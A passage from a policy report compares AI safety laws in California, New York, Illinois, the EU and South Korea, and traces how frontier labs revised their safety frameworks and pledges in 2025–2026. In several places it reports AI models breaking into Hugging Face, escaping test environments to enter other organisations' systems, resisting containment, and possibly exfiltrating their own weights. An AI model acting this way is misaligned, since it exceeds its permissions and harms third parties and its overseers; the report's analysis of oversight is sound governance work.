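- Companies no longer had to withhold a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.
- They did not need a way to shut a model down completely.
- They did not have to hire independent auditors.
- Firms renting out large amounts of computing power did not have to check their customers.
- Developers had to describe their security for model weights and follow that description, whereas SB 1047 would have required protection before training began.
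- The deadline for reporting incidents grew from 72 hours to 15 days.

The maximum fine under SB 53 is also lower, at $1 million. Under SB 1047, the maximum first fine depended on the cost of training and would have been at least $10 million. But SB 53 added the requirement to report regularly on internal use.

Newsom's main public objection to SB 1047 was that it focused on the largest models, yet SB 53 keeps the same computation threshold and reserves most duties for companies with high revenue. The legislature conceded that smaller developers might one day pose catastrophic risks and that it might then need another law. The two bills differ most in how much they require of large companies, which suggests that Newsom cared more about those requirements than about which companies were covered.

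The governor and his experts clearly pushed the bill towards disclosure, but it is harder to tell who asked for each deletion. OpenAI and much of Silicon Valley had opposed SB 1047. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 names its sponsors as the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project. These groups evidently preferred a weaker law to another veto.

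### New York's RAISE Act

New York's law lost its strictest clauses in two stages. Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) in March 2025, while SB 53 was still before the California legislature. His bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, required a yearly outside audit and protected employees who reported dangers. The version the legislature passed in June kept the ban but not the audit or the employee protection.

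Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after legislators agreed to change it. The amended version became law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley.

| Clause | Introduced, March 2025 | Passed, June 2025 | Amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release at unreasonable risk | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No | No |
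| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes | No | No |
| State can ask a court to order compliance | Yes | Yes | Not mentioned |
| Largest first fine for a company that spent $1 billion on training | $50 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Regular reports on risks from internal use | No | No | Yes |

The legislature removed the audit and the employee protections before the bill reached Hochul, though it is unclear who asked for this. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), from another law firm, Cooley, wrongly attributes their loss to the 2026 amendment.

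Hochul pressed for the later changes. In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". That is a reasonable complaint about the ban on "unreasonable" risk, a term the bill left undefined. But the amendment removed the ban instead of making it more precise. Much of the new text copies California's, including the definition of catastrophic risk.

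Amendments to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* reduced the range of incidents a company must report, one of the less visible losses from the bill. The June 2025 version required a company to report the theft of model weights, the failure of a critical control or a model acting without a user's request, if the event showed an increased risk of critical harm. The amended Act adopts California's definition, so a company need not report stolen weights unless somebody is hurt. The 72-hour reporting deadline remains but applies to fewer events.

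The amendment also replaced the law's spending test with a revenue test. Previously, the law covered any company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such models. Under the revenue test, a start-up that has spent several times that amount but still earns little is exempt from most of the duties.

New York went further than California in some respects. The sponsor's announcement, the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*, emphasises a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which developers will fund through fees. When Hochul signed the bill, she promised an office to receive incident reports, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) records. The office can also write regulations to carry out the law and consider requiring further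 reports. Companies must describe their frameworks "in detail", a phrase missing from the equivalent clause in California's law.

### The outside audit returns in Illinois

The audit requirement that New York's legislature dropped became law in Illinois a year later. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Several sentences in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* are almost identical to sentences in Gounardes's first draft, including one that requires developers to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance".

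From January 2028, each large developer must hire an auditor with experience of frontier AI safety. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on its premises and make no copies. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the law's rules on frameworks and transparency, explains any serious departures, and assesses the developer's internal controls.

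The developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. State officials also receive a redacted copy, whereas Gounardes's bill would have let New York's Attorney General see the whole report. A developer that doesn't arrange an audit can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation, the same as one that breaks its own framework.

METR describes this as a procedural audit. It checks whether a company wrote, published and followed its framework, but not whether its models are safe. A company could pass the audit even after releasing a dangerous model, if its framework allowed the release.

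Illinois also protects employees who work on catastrophic risks, in terms close to California's. It amended its general whistleblower law as well to forbid retaliation against people who in good faith disclose violations of SB 315. METR points out that the amendment doesn't specify whom they may tell, so it might protect an employee who goes to the press.

Dougherty (2026) reported for Capitol News Illinois that legislators estimated California, New York and Illinois together make up about 40% of the American AI market. The three states' laws are similar enough that a company could write one framework for all of them, though Levi and colleagues call the state laws a "patchwork", a complaint trade groups also made about DNA screening.

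### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, assess and reduce "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. It presumes that any model above its computation threshold is in this group, regardless of the developer's revenue, but the Commission can exempt a model above the threshold or include one below it.

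The Act leaves the details to the Code of Practice. Independent experts wrote the code for the Commission, which published it in July 2025. One of the chairs was Yoshua Bengio, a signatory of the Asilomar AI principles, so scientists helped draft the European rules. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code's safety and security chapter, but Meta has not.

METR's comparison shows that the code is much more specific than the state laws. The code's signatories have to consider harmful manipulation as well as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. They must set a security goal that covers at least insiders and non-state attackers. Under the code, insiders include models that try to copy their own weights out of the company.

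Signatories should also hire outside evaluators for each new model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe enough. The code recommends giving evaluators at least 20 working days before release. It also mentions access to versions of the model with few safeguards, because a model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out.

Deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm:

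| Incident | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious security breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

If a thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt, a signatory must tell the EU within five days, but the American state laws generally would not require a report.

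However, the public sees less in Europe than in the United States. Signatories send their full frameworks and a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. They need to publish only summaries, and only where publishing them helps to assess or reduce the risks.

Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) explains that the Commission can now demand documents, gain access to a model to evaluate it and order a company to correct a problem. It can also restrict access to a model in the EU, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). The maximum fine for a company with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion would be €300 million.

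The AI Office has few people to do this work. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement started, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The office has opened channels for complaints from the public, companies that build on others' models, and whistleblowers. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, has urged the office to use its powers more actively. According to 高, Benifei complained that the EU had learned from a company's blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face in July.

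### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea, which hosted the summit where companies made the Seoul commitments, passed its AI Basic Act in December 2024. Much of the act promotes the industry and regulates the labelling of AI-made content. It also requires developers of systems trained with at least 10^26 operations to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life, monitor safety incidents and report the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can investigate a company and order it to stop or correct a violation. But the maximum fine is tiny for a frontier developer, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

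### The fate of each voluntary clause

The table compares the laws with the White House and Seoul pledges. Its labels describe what each law requires, and breaking a softened clause can still lead to a fine.

| Voluntary clause | California | New York, as amended | Illinois | EU Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Strengthened: must follow it and justify changes | Strengthened: the same, in more detail | Strengthened: the same, with a yearly audit | Softened: the public may see only a summary |
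| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Softened: describe how it sets capability thresholds | Softened: the same | Softened: the same | Kept: set criteria for acceptable risk |
| Have outsiders test models | Softened: describe and disclose their role | Softened: the same | Softened: the same; the audit does not test models | Strengthened: outside evaluators for most new models |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Softened: describe its security and follow the description | Softened: the same | Softened: the same | Strengthened: a minimum level of security |
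| Share information about dangers | Strengthened: report within 15 days | Strengthened: within 72 hours | Strengthened: within 72 hours | Strengthened: within 2 to 15 days |
| Protect whistleblowers (not in the pledges) | Strengthened: a new ban on retaliation | Dropped from the bill before it passed | Strengthened: a new ban on retaliation | Strengthened: protection under the Code and EU whistleblower law |
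| Assess risks throughout a model's life, including internal use | Strengthened: regular summaries to the state | Strengthened: the same | Strengthened: the same | Kept, but the main report is due at release |
| Halt if risks stay too high | Softened: describe how it weighs risks before release | Softened: the same | Softened: the same | Kept: do not proceed while risks are unacceptable |

The American states strengthened companies' promises to disclose information and softened those that limit what a company may build or release. The leading companies were already publishing frameworks and test results, so a duty to do so changed little for them and mainly affected competitors that published less. A ban on releasing a dangerous model could force any of them to give up a product.

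### The halting commitment from Seoul to statute

Imagine that a company has trained a model that can give a novice expert-level help in making a biological weapon. The company has added safeguards, but outside testers keep getting round them. It wants to release the model anyway because a competitor is about to release a similar one.

At Seoul, the company would have promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its own thresholds. If it had named this ability as a threshold, releasing the model would have broken the promise, but nobody could have fined it under the pledge alone. Under SB 1047, California's Attorney General could have sued because the release created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have decided what was unreasonable, regardless of the company's thresholds.

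SB 53 has no such rule. It requires the company's framework to describe how the company approaches "reviewing assessments and adequacy of mitigations as part of the decision to deploy", but it doesn't dictate the decision. When the company releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment and the results, but it could report that its safeguards had failed and still comply.

The answer changes if the company has promised in its framework to withhold such a model. Releasing it would then violate SB 53, and the state could seek a penalty of up to $1 million. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million, the minimum for a large developer. The company could also rewrite the promise first. Because it has 30 days to publish changes, it could apparently release the model and explain the change weeks later.

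The June 2025 version of New York's law would have forbidden the release and let the Attorney General ask a court to stop it. It also counted a company's own use of a model as deployment, except for purposes such as development and testing. The amended law works like California's. Illinois adds an auditor, who may discover up to a year later that the company broke its framework but cannot stop a release.

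New York and Illinois forbid a large developer to develop or operate a frontier model only when it has not filed a form identifying its owners and contacts or has not paid its share of the regulator's costs. The penalty for a missing form is $1,000 a day.

The European rules come closest to the Seoul wording. Under the Code of Practice, a signatory may continue developing, selling or using a model only if it has determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must improve the safeguards, restrict the model or keep it off the market. As at Seoul, the company writes the criteria for acceptable risk. But it must justify its conclusion to the AI Office before release, and the Commission can evaluate the model and order the company to withdraw it. If a model's safeguards against a biological weapon failed, the company would have to persuade a regulator that the risk was still acceptable.

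None of the three state laws restricts training, so American state law covers the promise not to develop a dangerous model only when a company chooses to include it in its own framework.

### Disclosure or minimum standards

Critics of the state laws object that requiring a company to follow its own plan sets no minimum standard. Two companies could build equally dangerous models, and only the one that had promised more would risk a fine. This gives a company's lawyers a reason to replace "we will" with "we may". The Illinois audit does not solve this problem, because auditors confirm that companies comply "with their own standards" (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, *Show Your Work*, 2026).

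Defenders answer that legislators do not yet know enough to write good minimum standards. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, calls this an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people unprotected. On this view, SB 53 lets the companies, which have most of the expertise, design their own precautions and makes them disclose evidence that later laws can draw on. The report is well informed, but not all its authors are neutral observers. One has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the California office that receives the incident reports.

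The argument works well for capability thresholds and tests, which researchers are still learning to design. It is less convincing for a ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. SB 1047 would have let companies choose their methods and judged them by the risk that remained, so it did not depend on any particular test. Its weakness was that a company might not know until it was in court whether a judge would find its precautions reasonable.

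The case for SB 53 also depends on how much evidence it produces. Incident reports and summaries about internal use are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services must start publishing anonymised yearly totals in January 2027. If a model broke into another company's computers but nobody was hurt, the incident might not be counted, although the Carnegie report lists unauthorised access to external databases among the dangers that have become real. The report urges California to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

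SB 53 also gives no state agency the power to inspect a model or demand the tests behind a company's summary. The European Commission can do both. California would depend on whistleblowers, outside researchers and the rule against false statements to discover that a company had misreported its results.

American legislators also had no common standard to copy, because the companies had agreed at Seoul only that each would set its own thresholds. New York's new office may ask for more information, but the law doesn't give it express power to set a limit on risk. The Carnegie analysis accepts that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter".

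## How companies have revised and kept their own frameworks, 2025–2026

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all rewritten their safety frameworks since the start of 2025, while governments were basing laws on them. Each company's precautions now depend partly on what its competitors do.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic first loosened its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in October 2024. It still promised not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, but it relaxed the testing. It extended the interval between tests from three months to six months, explaining that the shorter interval had led to rushed work. It dropped the sixfold safety margin because it could not predict a model's progress that precisely. It also admitted some small breaches of the first version, such as finishing one round of tests three days late. In March 2025 the company dropped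 its promise to define the tests for the next safety level in advance, and in May it decided that its current security standard need not stop sophisticated insiders.

The promise to pause lasted until 24 February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to delay a "highly capable" model, such as one that could fit two years of recent AI progress into one, in only two situations:

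- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then wait until its own precautions are at least as good.

Anthropic has not promised to stop if a careless competitor is close behind. In 2023 it ruled out lowering its standards because of other companies' dangerous models. It may now cite such models as a reason, but it must publish a comparison with its competitors and explain why the benefits justify the risk. If the comparison plays a major part in the decision, both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve.

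Anthropic's reason is that if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for. PC Gamer reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation.

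Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. A reader commenting on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a LessWrong post, objected that Anthropic's employees had never described the commitment to pause as depending on other companies. Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, so the revision broke no rule. But the critics have a point, because a promise to pause needed to withstand pressure from competitors.

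The prospect of a pause was also meant to make companies work urgently on safeguards. A writer who helped METR develop the idea in 2023 recalls this as one of its goals in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Anthropic now tries to create that urgency with a public "roadmap" of safety goals. It will grade its own progress towards them, but describes them as "not hard commitments".

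Parts of the policy became stricter. Anthropic must publish a report on the overall risk of its models every three to six months. If a report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a reader would need to judge the risk, at least one outside reviewer without a financial interest in Anthropic must see a nearly complete version and publish comments. In April 2026 the company let the trust request such reviews and veto the choice of reviewers. Another outsider checks about once a year whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures. Illinois will require a similar check from 2028.

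*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, points out that Anthropic did not lower any existing safeguards and that the change affects more capable models. Anthropic used to list the safeguards that each future level of ability would require, but found this too rigid. It now recommends that every developer make a "strong argument" for safety at each threshold, while admitting that companies may disagree about what counts as one.

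### Allowances for competitors at OpenAI and Google

Ten months earlier, in April 2025, OpenAI had announced that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* gave this provision the most attention. OpenAI promised to announce any such change and to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

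OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced four risk levels with two thresholds. OpenAI will not release a model with "high" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches "critical", OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company made AI self-improvement a separate category and stopped tracking persuasion, which it thought did not meet its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found that argument unconvincing. He accepted that society has to deal with many aspects of persuasion but did not think this excused OpenAI.

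OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the revision focuses more sharply on the most important risks and sets stronger requirements for reducing them. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* agrees that the new version is better organised and welcomes its attention to models that might act against OpenAI from inside the company. But it says the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the framework doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be that a safeguard works.

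Google takes competitors' models into account in its ordinary risk assessment. Under the April 2026 version of its framework, it can consider whether another company already offers a similarly capable model with few safeguards, because Google's own model would then add little danger. Google argues that some precautions help society only if the whole industry adopts them. It can also accept a lower level of security than it recommends if that level matches what other companies apply to similar models.

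The same version added lower thresholds, at which Google begins to assess and reduce risks before they become severe. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, it also raised the recommended security for models that people could misuse, to guard against insiders and well-resourced criminals. Google DeepMind (2025) described an earlier revision, from September 2025, as an effort to match precautions to the severity of each risk.

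| Original clause | Anthropic, by May 2026 | OpenAI, by April 2025 | Google DeepMind, by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt if safeguards are not ready | Softened: only if Anthropic is well ahead or its competitors are careful | Kept: halt at "critical" until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards | Softened: safeguards against misuse are a condition of release, not of further development |
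| Capability thresholds | Softened: arguments for safety replace fixed tests and lists of safeguards | Persuasion dropped; self-improvement now separate | Strengthened: action begins at lower thresholds |
| Outside review | Strengthened: compulsory for some risk reports | Optional | Optional unless a law requires it |
| Same standards whatever competitors do | Softened | Softened | Softened |

OpenAI has since allowed more outside review than its documents require. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which the company published in November 2026, describes a pilot in which METR and three other organisations work inside OpenAI to examine its models and safeguards. OpenAI set rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication, but it could end the arrangement without breaking any promise in its framework.

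### One document for the law and another for the company

In December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The website TensorFeed says a company can revise the voluntary document whenever it wants but "cannot quietly walk back" the legal one. That is broadly right, though a company can also weaken the legal document openly.

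Anthropic's commitments on risk reports and outside reviews, and its conditional promises to delay a model, are all in its voluntary policy. That policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary sense, while the compliance document uses SB 53's definition. Breaking the voluntary policy would therefore probably not violate the framework that SB 53 enforces. The state could still act if Anthropic had made a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, because the rule against such statements applies whichever document they appear in.

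OpenAI followed in May 2026 with its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves both as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework it gives the EU. OpenAI (2026) calls the older Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach and says it includes practices beyond what the law requires.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework, voluntary | Frontier Governance Framework, for the law |
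|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Dangers | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Adds nuclear and radiological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control |
| Release | No release at "high" until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | No release while the remaining risk is above an acceptable level |
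| Development | Halt at "critical" until OpenAI has specified good enough safeguards | No such duty to halt |

The legal document is stricter in some ways. It covers smaller disasters and again includes manipulation, which the EU's code covers and OpenAI had stopped tracking a year earlier. But OpenAI calls its work on manipulation exploratory and sets no levels of danger for it. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the document has three tiers, and the top two largely repeat the "high" and "critical" thresholds. It does not assign specific safeguards to any tier, and it states only that OpenAI "may" consult outside experts.

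OpenAI probably included the rule on release because the EU's code calls for one. But because OpenAI used one document for both laws, California can apparently now fine it for breaking a rule that only the EU required. OpenAI still decides what is acceptable, using what it calls a "holistic judgment".

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI disputed this, saying it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53".

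Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that the model was the first to reach "high" for cybersecurity. At that level, the Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misuse and, if OpenAI used the model widely inside the company, safeguards against the model acting against its operators. The framework discusses this second danger "in conjunction with" an ability to act for long periods without human direction. This could mean the extra safeguards are required for every "high" model or only for one that also has that ability, and courts have not yet had to interpret such wording.

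California's Attorney General does not appear to have taken public action over the complaint. No regulator appears to have fined a frontier developer under SB 53 or the EU's rules for the most capable models by early December 2026, when the European Commission had been able to impose fines for only four months. The lack of penalties is therefore weak evidence that companies have complied, especially in California, where the state cannot inspect their models.

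### OpenAI's halting clause and the Astra model

OpenAI's promise to halt development was tested in August 2026. The company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the "critical" threshold. A model at that threshold can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

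OpenAI introduced stricter security for Astra, began monitoring the model's reasoning during training and testing, and paused only the activities that did not yet meet the new requirements. The company could argue that it had specified the necessary safeguards, which was all the clause required before work could continue. But it did not say that these measures met a "critical" standard. The promise to "halt" was weaker than the word suggests, because OpenAI itself decided when it had done enough to continue.

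Eleven days later, OpenAI paused some frontier training and began to rewrite the Preparedness Framework, as Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites Astra and the July incident when other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. New monitoring added about 20% to the company's computing costs, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was "critical" and described stronger safeguards for its release. The framework thus slowed OpenAI and cost it money, but the company never completely stopped developing the model.

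### Models held back from release

In November 2026 Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had internal models much more powerful than their public ones. The models had been hard to contain or control in tests, and many employees doubted that the companies could release them safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements might delay its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

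A company can therefore hold back a model without having made a binding promise to do so. In April, Anthropic had added a sentence to its policy confirming that it remained free to pause whenever it thought best. But Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. Employees may still use the model to write software or train its successor.

The frameworks are weaker on companies' internal use of models. OpenAI's legal document mainly covers released models, and applies to internal ones only "in some cases", when they might get around oversight. Anthropic promises to publish a discussion of the risks within 30 days of determining that an internal model is significantly more dangerous than its public ones.

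### Whether enforcement makes companies promise less

The timing partly supports the idea that companies promise less once a government can punish them for breaking their promises. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. But it had already moved its legal duties into a separate document, so deleting the commitment from its voluntary policy did little to protect it from a fine. OpenAI had made its allowance for competitors in April 2025, five months before California enacted SB 53, and Anthropic relaxed its tests in 2024, two weeks after Newsom vetoed SB 1047.

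Competition better explains the clauses about other companies, and it is the reason the companies themselves give. OpenAI has also argued that a developer that holds back alone can fall behind its competitors, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The threat is real enough, although a company has an obvious interest in blaming competitors for a decision that also helps its own business. Experience explains other changes, such as Anthropic's longer interval between tests, but not the end of the pause, since Anthropic did not claim to have learned that the dangers were smaller.

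The companies also revised their promises as their models came closer to the thresholds and the promises became harder to keep. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating AI research, but warned that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. Two weeks later it published a version of its policy without the promise to pause. Less than two weeks after Astra approached "critical", OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its framework.

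Enforcement seems to have had more influence on where companies put their promises. OpenAI kept its duty to halt development in a document that SB 53 probably does not enforce, and Anthropic did the same with its conditional promises to delay a model. But OpenAI also put a rule against unsafe releases into its legal document, as the EU's code called for. If a law enforces only what companies choose to promise, they can leave their most demanding promises in a voluntary document. They have less room to do so when the law sets the minimum.

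## New pledges, executive action and national bills in 2026

By early December 2026, Congress had not set a national minimum standard for frontier AI. In 2025, some Republican leaders had instead tried to stop states from making their own rules. A clause in that summer's budget bill would have kept states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1, according to Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight*.

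President Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to list the state laws it considered too burdensome, and states that kept such laws could lose some federal broadband funding. Like NIH in 1976, the order attached a condition to funding, but this condition was meant to discourage regulation.

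A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so federal pre-emption still required a statute or a court ruling. States kept legislating after Trump's order. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and Illinois adopted its audit law the following July.

### Executive Order 14409 and the withdrawal of two models

In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the government test early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) leads the tests. It grew out of an AI safety institute that the Biden administration founded.

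Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in early June, extended the invitation to other frontier developers. Companies can let the government assess an unreleased model's abilities and risks up to 30 days before they give the model to trusted partners. Liu explains that the administration chose a short period because it thought a longer one might slow American innovation. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licensing. Some people in industry called it a sensible first attempt, while critics called it toothless.

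Ten days later, the Commerce Department issued the export-control order that barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's two newest models. Under American export rules, giving a foreign national access to controlled technology can count as an export even inside the United States. A company that serves millions of people online cannot easily tell which of them are foreign, so Anthropic had to withdraw the models from everyone until 1 July.

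Some analysts call the result licensing in practice, because a company thinking of skipping the review must now consider that officials could take its model off the market overnight. No published rule links the review to such a penalty, but Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) write in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the administration already does.

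The reviews differ from normal licensing, in which an applicant can read the criteria and usually appeal against a refusal. Many details of the government's process remained confidential in August (Tucker 2026, *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*). The administration met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies that month to clear up confusion about the rules, but Nolan (2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*) found smaller developers unhappy with the secrecy. Democrats in Congress were still asking for answers in October (Gold 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). The secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge how voluntary the reviews are, and companies cannot be sure what would satisfy the government.

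### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

The next pledges followed a series of security incidents. In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then reported four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta also disclosed an incident.

On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, also known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon, which had signed the White House pledges of 2023, were not among the six. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of protection that each company should have:

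- controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and use, and that keep it from hacking into other systems;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and the company fixes any problems;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

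The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards.

The new accord was stricter than the 2023 pledges about how a company supervises itself, because those pledges had not mentioned auditors or boards. It was weaker on what a company may release, since none of its four layers includes a capability threshold or repeats the commitment to halt that companies made at Seoul. A company has to fix the problems its auditors find, but it has not promised to hold back the model in the meantime.

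Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no mechanism for enforcing it. When reporters asked about misuse, Trump said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA could deal with it. Duball noted that Trump left out the Federal Trade Commission, the agency best placed to punish a company for breaking a public promise.

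The signatories and the White House disagreed about what should come next. The accord states that, over time, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or ...". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was only "a start", and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg used the same words. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated it as the final step. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord as a step towards self-regulation that left some questions open.

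Two weeks earlier, a coalition of advocacy groups had told the Senate that voluntary pledges were not enough. Their letter, published by ARI (2026), asked for safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and no weakening of strong state laws. The signatories included the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the Asilomar AI Principles.

### The bill that Cruz blocked

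On the day of the accord, Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, asked for unanimous consent to pass a bill for compulsory reviews. A single objection can block such a request, and Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) confirms that Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, objected. The Senate therefore never voted on the bill, which was so new that it did not yet have a number.

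Warner's bill would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with the power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have had to give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release, compared with a maximum review of 30 days under Trump's order. They would have had 30 days to report most safety incidents, twice as long as California allows, and 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security.

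Cruz thought the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws. He was already working on a different bill with the majority leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. In *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, Gold (2026) quoted people who considered it the only one with a chance of passing before 2027.

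### Deadlines for the auditors

The accord contained no dates. In early December the six companies agreed some with a White House task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
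| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and aim to hold a meeting of the board committee |

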